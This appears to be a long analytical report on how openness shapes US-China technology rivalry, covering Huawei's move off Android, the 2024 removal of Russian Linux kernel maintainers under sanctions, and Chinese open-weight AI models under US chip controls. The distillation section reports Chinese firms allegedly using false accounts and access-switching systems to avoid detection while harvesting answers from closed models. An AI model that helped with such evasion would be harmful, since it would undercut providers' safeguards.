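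But a company can develop a kernel for years without moving its phones to it. Although Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had the same access to Android's open code and worked under the same government, they stayed with Android and kept Google's services on their phones abroad. Honor, a Huawei brand until Huawei sold it in 2020 to keep it clear of the restrictions, did the same. If open code led phone makers to break away, some of these companies should have done so too. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei had more engineers than most of them and designed its own chips, so it might have tried to break away even without the listing.

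Huawei left Android in China but kept an Android-based system abroad, even though losing Google's apps did more damage abroad. Fear of further US action explains this better than a shortage of Google software, which would have had the opposite effect. Huawei had seen how quickly an American company could withdraw its services, and only the Chinese market was large and friendly enough for it to build a replacement.

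Android's openness also let Huawei go on selling phones that used the public code and ran existing apps for more than five years after the listing, while it built its own system. If Android had been entirely closed, as Apple's iOS is, Huawei would have had to finish a replacement in 2019 or stop selling smartphones. Those years are fair evidence that openness helps rivals. But the same open code had kept Huawei on an American-led platform until 2019, and might have kept it there longer without the restriction, which appears to have been the main reason Huawei left.

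### Why Iran waited and Huawei built

Iranian programmers could have set up a private code host with free software, some of which runs on a hobby computer. But a private host would not have connected them to the millions of other programmers on GitHub, so they needed the company to reopen their accounts. GitHub lobbied for them, and the Treasury could agree without abandoning its policy, because the US government also wants Iranians to have tools that the Iranian government does not control. Iranian users still depend on the United States, since the Treasury could withdraw the licence, but neither government treated access to a code host as a contest it had to win.

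Huawei had money, engineers and a home market where app makers would follow it. Officials in both countries also saw more at stake. Beijing presents HarmonyOS as a national achievement, and some American lawmakers want to stop it from spreading abroad, according to Gizchina. Tension has therefore continued even as Huawei has come to rely less on Google, although the Entity listing and the wider trade dispute probably account for most of that tension.

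Lifting the restrictions would also affect the two countries differently. Iranian programmers returned to GitHub once it reopened because the people they wanted to work with were still there. If Washington let Google serve Huawei again, Huawei would probably welcome the Play store on its phones in Europe. But in China, the banks and delivery companies that have rewritten their apps for HarmonyOS would have little reason to undo the work.

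## Linux removes Russian maintainers

In October 2024, Linux kernel developers removed 11 people with Russian ties from the project's official list of maintainers. They applied sanctions based on where people worked, whereas GitHub had applied US sanctions based on where users lived. The kernel is the core of Android and of desktop and server systems such as Ubuntu. The 11 lost their formal say in how it developed, but they could still download, use and change it.

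### Who decides what goes into the kernel

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel by emailing a patch, a file showing which lines to add and delete, to a public mailing list. A maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel reviews the patch, often asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects it. More than 100 maintainers collect accepted patches in their own repositories, according to the kernel documentation page *Linux kernel project continuity*. Linus Torvalds, the Finnish programmer who created Linux in 1991, normally merges these patches into the official version.

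Theodore Ts'o (2024), who maintains one of the Linux kernel's file systems, describes the kernel's governance as a benevolent dictatorship in *Concerns over transparency of informal kernel groups*. A maintainer can refuse patches from a particular source, and a developer who objects can appeal to Torvalds. Developers who dislike Torvalds's decisions can fork the code, though Ts'o joked that people would probably think him mad if he announced his own kernel. In a later message, Ts'o added that the Linux Foundation pays Torvalds's salary but does not decide which code he accepts.

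A public text file called MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part of the Linux kernel. According to the kernel's *List of maintainers*, developers should mail patches to the maintainers of the relevant part and copy its reviewers. Each entry also has a status, which shows, for example, whether anyone is paid for the work.

People removed from the maintainers file can still send patches and comment on other people's. But they are no longer listed as contacts for their drivers, the code that lets the kernel work with particular devices, and they no longer have the authority to accept or refuse changes to them. An open-source developer told The Insider, for its article *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*, that removal complicates a person's work on the kernel but does not end it.

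### October 2024

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux Foundation employee who maintains the kernel's stable versions, posted the patch on 18 October. He gave "various compliance requirements" as the reason, and wrote that the people he was removing could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Geert Uytterhoeven, another senior kernel developer, called this "very vague" and feared it would open the door to abuse, according to The Insider's *I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?*

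Two days later the patch reached Torvalds in a batch of other updates, and he merged it without the usual public review. A developer called WangYuli asked Kroah-Hartman about it and got a private reply that referred any questions to company lawyers.

On 23 October, Kexy Biscuit (2024) submitted a patch to undo the removals. Biscuit asked who would be next, and whether unexplained "compliance" might one day require a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, like the one developers had found in the XZ compression software that spring.

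Torvalds replied the same day that the change was "not getting reverted" and blamed Russian trolls for much of the outcry. He wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing" and told people who had not heard of the sanctions on Russia to read the news. "I'm Finnish," he added. "Did you think I'd be *supporting* Russian aggression?" He still didn't explain which rule applied or to whom.

One of the 11, Serge Semin, resigned from kernel work the next morning in a message to the mailing list, *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* (Semin, 2024). He counted 518 patches of his own over seven years and 253 by other people that he had reviewed or approved. When he asked a senior maintainer for the reason for his removal, he got an apology, a mention of sanctions and advice to talk to his company's lawyer. He wrote that he had no such lawyer because he had worked on the kernel purely as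 a volunteer for more than a year. He objected most to how he was removed, without warning, review or thanks. He wrote that even if he could still send patches, his motivation to do so as a volunteer had "simply vanished".

James Bottomley, another kernel maintainer, answered a few hours later with an apology and the first real explanation. Bottomley (2024) summarised the legal advice, which was that nobody can be in the MAINTAINERS file if their company is on the US Treasury's SDN List, falls under another OFAC sanctions programme, or is owned by a company on the list. He wrote that Semin's employer was on the list, and that the "documentation" Kroah-Hartman wanted was evidence that a person's employer was not. He offered to add Semin to the kernel's credits file, and hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury so that the developers would not have to take out existing patches.

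*No Russians in my Kernel! Geopolitics Reaches Linux Project* (Das, 2024) reports that Bottomley had only just received clearance to publish the advice. But when another developer asked whom he represented, he said he had "no official capacity at all" and was passing on the views of several people he would not name.

### Who was removed, and who came back

Eleven people were removed, according to a count from Biscuit's patch, which restores every deleted line. Nine were maintainers, and the other two, Sergey Shtylyov and Vladimir Georgiev, were only reviewers. News reports put the number at 11, "close to a dozen" or "a dozen or so", but "11 maintainers" is slightly too high because it includes the two reviewers.

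Ten of the 11 had addresses ending in .ru. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, kirr (2024), in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, searched the old version of the file and found that everyone with a Russian address had been removed. Three of the ten used mail.ru, a public email service, so their addresses didn't identify an employer. The eleventh, Semin, used Gmail, so whoever drew up the list must have looked at more than addresses. Oleksiy Protas (2024), replying to Semin's farewell, pointed out that his GitHub profile listed his workplace as Baikal Electronics, a sanctioned Russian chip company.

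Software Freedom Conservancy's *Linux banned Russian contributors* suggests that the project suspended people first and planned to check them one by one afterwards. Abylay Ospan's case fits this account. His maintainer entries listed an email address at NetUP, a Russian company. On 23 October he sent a patch from an Amazon address asking for his six television-related drivers back, and Kroah-Hartman approved it (Ospan's patch, 2024). Sergey Kozlov, who had maintained five of the six with him from a NetUP address, did not return with him.

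It is less certain whether all the others worked for sanctioned organisations. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reports that they all worked for such organisations or for companies that sanctioned firms own or control. The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community* reports only that most had links to sanctioned companies or to organisations that the Russian government controls or backs. Bottomley publicly confirmed that Semin worked for a sanctioned organisation. If the project did suspend maintainers before checking who they worked for, some probably lost their roles because of their email addresses.

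### Why unpaid help can break sanctions law

The legal problem was that Semin's employer was on the SDN List. Semin himself was not accused of breaking any law, and his kernel work was unpaid, but the ban on dealing with listed parties applies even if no money changes hands. MarcB (2024), in *People required to comply*, quotes the standard US wording, which prohibits giving services to a blocked party and also "the receipt of any contribution or provision of funds, goods, or services" from one.

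A maintainer reviews other people's code and fixes faults, and American companies use the result. If an engineer does this as part of a job at a sanctioned company, that company is arguably providing a service to Americans. An American who explains how to improve the engineer's patch may also be providing a service to the company.

The rule also covers companies that are not on any list. OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more SDNs together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. For example, a software firm is blocked if one listed bank owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. One of the removed maintainers, Dmitry Rokosov, used an email address at SberDevices, a subsidiary of the listed bank Sberbank. If Sberbank owns at least half of SberDevices, Americans must treat SberDevices as blocked too.

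Monsieuricon, who describes himself as a Russian in a senior post at the Linux Foundation, debated with tusooa whether the removals were racist. Speaking for himself and not the Foundation, he thought that large American corporations faced more risk than the Foundation did, because their engineers work on the kernel every day. A change to code that a sanctioned company's employee maintains could count as benefiting that company.

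This reasoning is weakest for volunteers. If Semin reviewed code in his own evenings, it is hard to see what Baikal Electronics gave anyone. A regulator might answer that a sanctioned company could tell its staff to contribute as individuals, and that a foreign reviewer could not check. The project's lawyers had to advise without a clear ruling from OFAC. Sanctions penalties also follow strict liability, so a person can be penalized without knowing that the other party is on the list. Dropping 11 people did the project little harm compared with a possible fine, and its caution resembles GitHub's in 2019.

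Moving to Switzerland, as RISC-V did, would have helped Linux very little, because American law would still have bound its American maintainers and Switzerland has its own sanctions.

### What the Linux Foundation now advises

Developers at an invitation-only maintainers' meeting in Vienna had apparently heard the rationale for the removals in September 2024, before the patch. In December, Uytterhoeven wrote in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, posted as geert (2024), that he was still waiting for the Foundation's lawyers to explain it publicly. He also wanted an apology to anyone removed by mistake.

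In *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*, published on 29 January 2025, the Linux Foundation accepts that the application of sanctions to open source is "not 100% well defined" and that OFAC has not given clear guidance. But most sanctions programmes exempt "informational materials", and OFAC appears to count source code among them. Receiving finished code from a sanctioned party is therefore safer than developing code with that party.

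Suppose an engineer at a sanctioned Russian company finds a memory fault in the kernel and emails an unsolicited patch that fixes it but has a mistake on one line. Normally an American maintainer would point out the mistake and ask for a new version. Under the Foundation's advice, she can correct the line herself and accept the patch, but she should not discuss it with the engineer or ask him to change it.

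This explains why a project might accept someone's patch but refuse him as a maintainer, since a maintainer's job is largely such discussions. It also takes away much of what a newcomer gains from working on the kernel. Semin said he learned a lot from his first reviewers, and thanked them for "very-very-very tough" reviews that made him rework whole sets of patches. An engineer at a listed company can no longer safely get that training from Americans.

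The Foundation also advises developers to be wary of code that mainly benefits a listed company, such as a driver that makes its processor work with Linux, even if the company pays someone in an unsanctioned country to submit it. It adds that a project that requires contributors to sign a licence agreement cannot accept a signed agreement from a listed party, because the agreement itself would be a forbidden contract.

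In April 2025, developers of OpenBMC, open-source software for managing servers, cited the Linux Foundation's guidance when discussing some of their own maintainers and contributors. One of them, Fertser (2025), picked out the passages most relevant to their community in *Update on some maintainers / contributors*. The Foundation has since turned the guidance into a standing guide, *US OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration* (2025), though the law behind it seems no clearer.

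### Why Huawei's developers stayed

Huawei's engineers kept working on the kernel after the US added the company to its Entity List in 2019. Shortly after the listing, the Linux Foundation (2019) pointed out that US export rules exclude published software, including open-source software. Kernel developers write and discuss their code in public, so an American maintainer can usually answer a Huawei engineer without a licence.

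| What the engineer wants to do | Employer on the Entity List, such as Huawei | Employer on the SDN List, such as Semin's |
|---|---|---|
| Download and use the kernel | Allowed | Allowed by the kernel's licence |
| Send an unsolicited patch | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Discuss the patch with an American maintainer | Allowed if the material is public | Risky |
| Serve as a maintainer | Allowed | Not allowed, on the project's legal advice |

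Jiaxun Yang (2024), a kernel developer, searched for Huawei on the OFAC page that Bottomley had recommended and found it listed under a programme aimed at companies linked to China's military. But that programme is separate from the SDN List and restricts American investment in the companies' securities. The Foundation now warns developers in its guidance that the search page covers several lists and that the guidance applies only to SDN sanctions.

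Huawei employees wrote 260 (about 1.8 per cent) of the changes in version 6.19 of the kernel, released in early 2026. Because of the legal distinction, a company that Washington treats as a serious strategic rival still helps to write software that American companies rely on. But if the Treasury added Huawei to the SDN List, the kernel's maintainers would presumably have to treat its engineers as they treated Semin.

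### What Russia lost

The removals did not take any capability away from the Russian state. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can still use every new version of Linux, including the security fixes, because the licence doesn't exclude anyone.

The removals reduced Russian engineers' influence and left some drivers without the people who knew them best. Biscuit's patch shows that 17 parts of the kernel lost every maintainer named in their entries. Ospan returned as a maintainer of six, leaving 11 without a named maintainer, including a file system and a driver for private network connections. The maintainers of larger areas of the kernel can still accept fixes to this code, but they have less time for it and usually know it less well.

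Semin accounted for five of the 11. Some of his drivers were for Baikal chips and matter mostly in Russia. Others support circuit designs from Synopsys, an American company whose designs appear in many firms' chips, so users outside Russia also lost a maintainer. He left unfinished work on a driver that detects memory errors and asked colleagues to take it over. He thought this work would benefit every system with that type of memory controller.

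The loss may be lasting for Baikal Electronics. The company can keep its own drivers and adapt them to each new kernel, but it would have to do alone the work that other chip companies share with the wider community. Protas found signs that the trouble began earlier, when kernel developers refused a submission Semin made from his Baikal address.

Ivan Panchenko, co-founder of a Russian database company, told Russian media that Russians' contribution to the kernel was "not that significant" and that nothing critical would happen. He expected maintainers to keep accepting general patches from Russia. An expert at Kaspersky, the Russian security company, was more worried that reviewers might trust Russian patches less, which would make it harder for Russian companies to get the changes they need into the official version.

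### The plan for a separate community

Russia's digital ministry called the removals "an act of discrimination" and said it would work with friendly countries on an "alternative structure". According to The Record, it was unclear whether the ministry had discussed this with any other country, or whether it was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds kicked the Russians out of Linux* presented the plan as already under way, but the ministry had only promised it. No rival kernel community with a significant following outside Russia seems to have resulted.

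Panchenko thought that Russian developers might produce separate versions of Linux. They could easily copy the code, but keeping up with the official kernel would be difficult, since version 6.19 alone contained more than 14,000 changes from people at 227 known employers. A Russian fork that keeps copying these changes still follows decisions that Torvalds and his maintainers make. If it stops, its developers have to write their own security fixes and support for new hardware, and foreign companies have little reason to help them.

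Russia's position therefore differs from Huawei's after Huawei lost Google's apps. Russia still gets the whole kernel for free, and would need a lot of resources to gain influence over a much smaller project. This may be why an angry announcement led to so little duplicated work.

### Can a project be neutral if its developers are not?

Critics of the removals had two complaints, and the reply about US law answers only one. The first was that politics had no place in Linux. Harald Welte, who helped create the kernel's network filter, wrote in *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers* that the kernel community no longer felt like the one he remembered. *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source body OpenUK, called the decision "alarming" because open source at its heart lets anyone take part. But she found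 it understandable that governments worry about risk in software that so many companies depend on.

Bottomley replied that much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, and that "we can't ignore the requirements of US law". This is hard to dispute, because an open-source licence cannot give an American permission to deal with a blocked company. Some developers didn't want neutrality anyway. Protas told Semin that Baikal's products ended up in the rockets and drones he saw exploding outside his window every night.

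The second complaint was about secrecy, and the critics were largely right. US law may have required the removals, but it is not obvious why it would have required a patch that bypassed review or a three-month wait for written guidance. Bottomley apologised for the handling within a week, but by then many developers had concluded that the project was punishing people for being Russian. A sentence explaining that the removals concerned employers on the SDN List might have prevented much of that. Nobody has given a reason for the silence, though lawyers may have had reasons they could not share.

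It is difficult to measure how much trust the project lost. Huawei's contributions in 2026 suggest that large companies did not leave, but they have strong commercial reasons to stay, and volunteers have fewer. Semin warned that the removals sent "a bad signal" to newcomers and hobbyists, and counts of contributions don't include people who were deterred from sending a first patch.

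## China's open-weight models under US chip controls

Chinese companies can publish the weights of an AI model without American approval, so the US government has concentrated on restricting the chips needed to train one. Since the first chip controls in October 2022, Chinese companies have gone from building on American open-weight models to publishing the ones that developers download most. Some researchers think the controls helped cause this shift. If they are right, openness is partly a result of the rivalry as well as an influence on it.

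### What the controls block

The Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Jin and colleagues recount that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. The 2023 rules restricted the H800 as well. When the US government later required licences for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, the company took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory.

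Chinese chips are only a partial substitute for American ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend chips reach about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model. The House Select Committee on China has concluded that China still cannot make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, and so depends on computing power in foreign data centres. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, illustrates the difference with the biggest training runs of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, some 33 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

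The November 2026 rule is meant to block remote access to the foreign data centres. It requires a licence above the computing power of about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). DeepSeek used 512 H800s for the training that produced R1, so a job of that size would still fall under the threshold, but training a model with trillions of parameters would almost certainly exceed it.

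### Did the controls push programmers towards open models?

Jin and colleagues looked for an answer in GitHub's records of forks. A fork is a copy of someone else's repository that a user makes in their own account by pressing a button. A few forks become separately maintained versions, like the fork of the jet-engine program in the invented example of Norland and Sudria, but most don't. People also fork a project to propose a correction or just to keep a copy.

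The study covers the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and the rounds of export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, Jin and colleagues compared the number of forks with the number in the week before. For every 1,000 repositories related to large language models, users they classed as Chinese made 143 extra forks a week, and users they classed as American made 12.

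They then made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models and subtracted the result, to remove the effect of anything that made Chinese programmers busier on GitHub in general. They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to Americans, about making models smaller and cheaper to run. They suggest that programmers who are unsure of getting hardware or foreign services turn to models they can run and change themselves, but they describe the link only as an association.

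The pattern does not prove that the controls were the cause. Jin and colleagues did not know where users lived, so they counted every fork made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American, which gives China 18 hours and the United States six. A burst of forks spread evenly around the clock would therefore look three times as large in China as in the United States. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses for its public records, the "Chinese" hours also include the whole European working day and the American morning. The difference they found is nearly twelvefold, so the unequal hours probably don't explain all of it, but they make the figures hard to use as a comparison of the two countries.

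Other events may also have affected activity in those weeks. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and programmers would have copied its repository even without the controls. The week before the October 2022 controls was a national holiday in China, which makes the following weeks look busy by comparison, though subtracting the other repositories should remove most of this effect. Two of the four events came before ChatGPT, when far fewer people anywhere were working with language models.

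The larger limitation is that a fork shows interest in using open software, much of it American. Even a perfect version of this study would show only that the controls made programmers want open models, not that the controls made Alibaba or DeepSeek publish any.

### Other reasons to give a model away

Chinese companies had plenty of reasons to publish their models that had little to do with chips. One was being behind competitors. In March 2024, when Moonshot AI still kept its models closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that if he had a leading model, publishing it "would very likely be irrational", but that laggards might do so. Moonshot was publishing its models by the following summer. Mladenovic and colleagues' model of who chooses openness likewise predicts that players who are far behind gain most from opening.

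In August 2025 Yang said the decision to publish was based partly on belief and partly on market tactics. Kotasthane and colleagues report that he thinks publication does not improve the base model, but helps a company find customers who build specialised products on it, such as an assistant for lawyers.

Price competition is another reason Chinese developers publish their weights. Companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese authorities by early 2026, and Chinese consumers are less willing than others to pay for software. High prices soon drive users away, and a developer that already charges almost nothing for access gives up little revenue by publishing its weights. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that the price war continued as the models got bigger. Alibaba can afford to give models away more easily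 than most companies because it rents out computing power. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for that business, and Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to September 2025. Stanford HAI considers the long-term prospects uncertain for companies that sell only models.

Publishing openly also helps companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said contributing to it earned the company respect. Luong notes that widely downloaded models helped young companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers and investors.

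Foreign distrust of Chinese servers gives Chinese companies another reason to release their models' weights. A European bank that would never send customers' messages to a server in Hangzhou may be willing to download a model made there and run it in Frankfurt. A Chinese company can therefore reach more foreign users by releasing weights than by offering a hosted service, and this would be true even if it could buy every Nvidia chip it wanted.

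Chinese state policy has favoured open source since before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace official support to a 2015 strategy on the internet economy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". He also called for security and control in the same speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. Government support probably matters more for keeping companies open than for making them open. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, though DeepSeek's success abroad showed officials what open models could do for China's standing.

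One explanation attributes China's open-weight models directly to the chip controls. It holds that Chinese companies give models away because they lack the chips to serve enough customers themselves. A company that sells access to its model needs more chips as its users increase, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own chips. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They point out that Alibaba has more AI chips than any other Chinese company and also publishes the most models, whereas several start-ups with few chips first tried to stay closed. Meta published Llama without being under any controls. They add that many Chinese data centres have spare capacity.

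The Alibaba example is strong, although Alibaba's cloud business gives it a reason to publish that a start-up lacks. Spare capacity is weaker evidence. Luong puts utilisation at 20 to 30 per cent in some inland regions with subsidised electricity, but an idle data centre with older chips in Gansu may not be much use for serving a very large model to customers in Shanghai. The controls may have mattered more indirectly. As long as they keep Chinese companies behind the leaders, those companies remain in the position in which Yang said publishing makes sense.

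### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The release caused technology shares to lose roughly $1 trillion in value. DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000. This figure covers only the final stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model to reason, so comparing it with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend is misleading.

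Alibaba's Qwen models drew less attention but spread further. In 2024 Alibaba published more than 100 Qwen 2.5 models in many sizes, so developers could choose one to fit a laptop or a server. By March 2026 other people had uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen models to Hugging Face, and by August more than 200,000. Epoch AI counted 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, according to Luong. The American total was higher throughout but grew at a slower rate, from 213 to 622.

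Moonshot came closest to the leading closed models. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn and published its weights in November, when the model topped the ranking of open models on the comparison site Agent Arena.

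### How far behind are they?

People who say Chinese models are "seven months behind" and people who say they have "90 per cent of the capabilities" are often talking about different things.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test score, January 2026 (Luong) | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 both at 47 | Results on a set of standard tests |
| General time lag, April 2026 (Mahmood) | About seven months | How long ago American models could do as much |
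| Time lag in cybersecurity (AISI) | Four to seven months | The same, for open-weight models on hacking and defence tasks |
| Ability to build exploits, September 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee) | About five months | Time between a restricted American model and a comparable open one |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Axios) | Chinese models in the top five places | Amount of text processed through one marketplace |

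In January, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2's test scores at a quarter of the price ($1.20 against $4.81 per million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure text). Chinese and US developers have both released newer models since. Test scores are easy to check but also easy to misread, because developers know which tests people watch and can train for them.

A time lag is more useful for thinking about a race because it is an estimate of the lead, but it depends on the task. Mahmood told Congress the lag was about seven months for AI in general, while the five-month figure concerns one skill and one Chinese company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in the spring. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since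 January 2025, but Americans may still download its models.

The figure of "something like 90%" is a rough description from Chan (2026), in the Brookings Institution explainer *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, and it is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. If one model gets each step of a ten-step job right 99 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, the second is about nine-tenths as accurate on a single step. But it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the first. This difference hardly matters for summarising a customer's complaint but matters a great deal for running a research project.

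OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, measures popularity among price-conscious programmers and leaves out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT. American models received 93 per cent of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. This figure and OpenRouter's can both be right, since programmers choose models for their products differently from how people choose a chatbot.

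### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the steps of a calculation or the commands an AI agent used to fix a program, the weaker model learns those too. The company never gets the stronger model's weights through this process. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model, using R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. It claimed that one of the Qwen-based models could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

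The dispute is about distillation without the model owner's consent. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026. Google and xAI have also complained, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had used an internal system that switched between ways of accessing the model to avoid detection.

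Some outside evidence supports him. K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. An earlier Kimi model, K2, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in how it used software tools more closely than some of Anthropic's own models resemble each other. Neither finding is conclusive, because the internet now contains a lot of Claude's writing, and a company could collect some of it with its ordinary training data.

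On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. A House Homeland Security Committee report that drew on the agencies' advisory described how companies used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers used for distillation.

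Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters. Laboratories everywhere do distil models, usually their own, and Kratsios himself said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in developing AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic object that their terms of service forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. The Chinese defence also does not address the use of false accounts, which a company would have little reason to create if it expected the model's owner to agree.

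Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to the narrowing gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan doubts that a company could get as close as Moonshot did with K3 by distillation alone, and credits Chinese talent and investment. He also says it is hard to tell an ordinary heavy user from a company collecting training data.

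### What came from open releases and what from closed services

Most of the American models that Chinese companies are accused of distilling were closed, so OpenAI and Anthropic would face distillation even if no American had ever released a model's weights.

Chinese companies' use of open releases is easier to document and mostly lawful. They built early models on Llama, as Stanford HAI found, and used programming tools that Meta and Google had published. In late 2025, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next leading model closed, partly because DeepSeek and others had used Llama to catch up, according to Luong. Meta couldn't withdraw the Llama models it had already released, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could close accounts. By November 2026 they had shut Moonshot out so effectively that it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to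 Google and Meta models for distillation*).

American companies also learned from the publication of R1, a Chinese model, just as Chinese companies had learned from Llama. R1 popularized the mixture-of-experts design for very large models, though it did not introduce it. A model with this design uses only the relevant part of its parameters for each word. The design is now standard in leading models.

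Openness affects who benefits from distillation. If Moonshot distilled Fable and then published K3, it gave everyone abilities that Anthropic had meant to sell under its own safeguards. A closed K3 would have strengthened one Chinese company, but American start-ups and criminals can also use the published version.

### Two loops

Luong thinks Washington is paying attention to only half of China's strategy. Her paper describes two processes that she expects to reinforce each other. In the first, which is digital, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt and improve it, and the improved versions attract more users. In the second, which takes place in factories, warehouses and robots, open models are cheap enough for manufacturers to install widely. Each installation produces data that competitors can't find on the internet, and developers use that data to make better models.

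A factory that wants to spot faulty parts can adapt a small vision model to pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware, without needing a trillion-parameter model. In one factory in Guangdong, AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Chip controls do little to stop such uses, since they cover the advanced chips that companies use to train the largest models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is aiming for wide use more than for the most powerful model.

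Good evidence supports the digital process, at least for small models. When Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 versions that others had adapted, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage shrank as the models got larger, which fits Yang's remark that publication did not improve Moonshot's base model. It is also unclear why the benefit should go mainly to China, since an American developer can download an improved Qwen as easily as a Chinese developer can.

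There is less evidence for the industrial process, and much of the evidence against it comes from Luong. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data between companies. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 per cent in the United States, although its coverage of China was poorer. One factory's savings do not show that its data improved anyone's model. The argument is still a forecast, though a plausible one, and China's huge manufacturing sector gives the country an advantage if the process works.

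### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the report's subjects, including the origins of the models, possible distillation, and the weakness of American alternatives. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, used three companies as case studies.

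Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

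These companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the chairmen accept that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. The chairmen also warn that much of the use is hard to trace. Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in public records. Papers by researchers at American companies mention Qwen and DeepSeek, but American patents almost never do, perhaps because lawyers prefer not to draw attention to the models.

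The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies kept buying their cheap equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers are selling at a loss, with state support, to make foreigners dependent, and that the terms are already getting stricter, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

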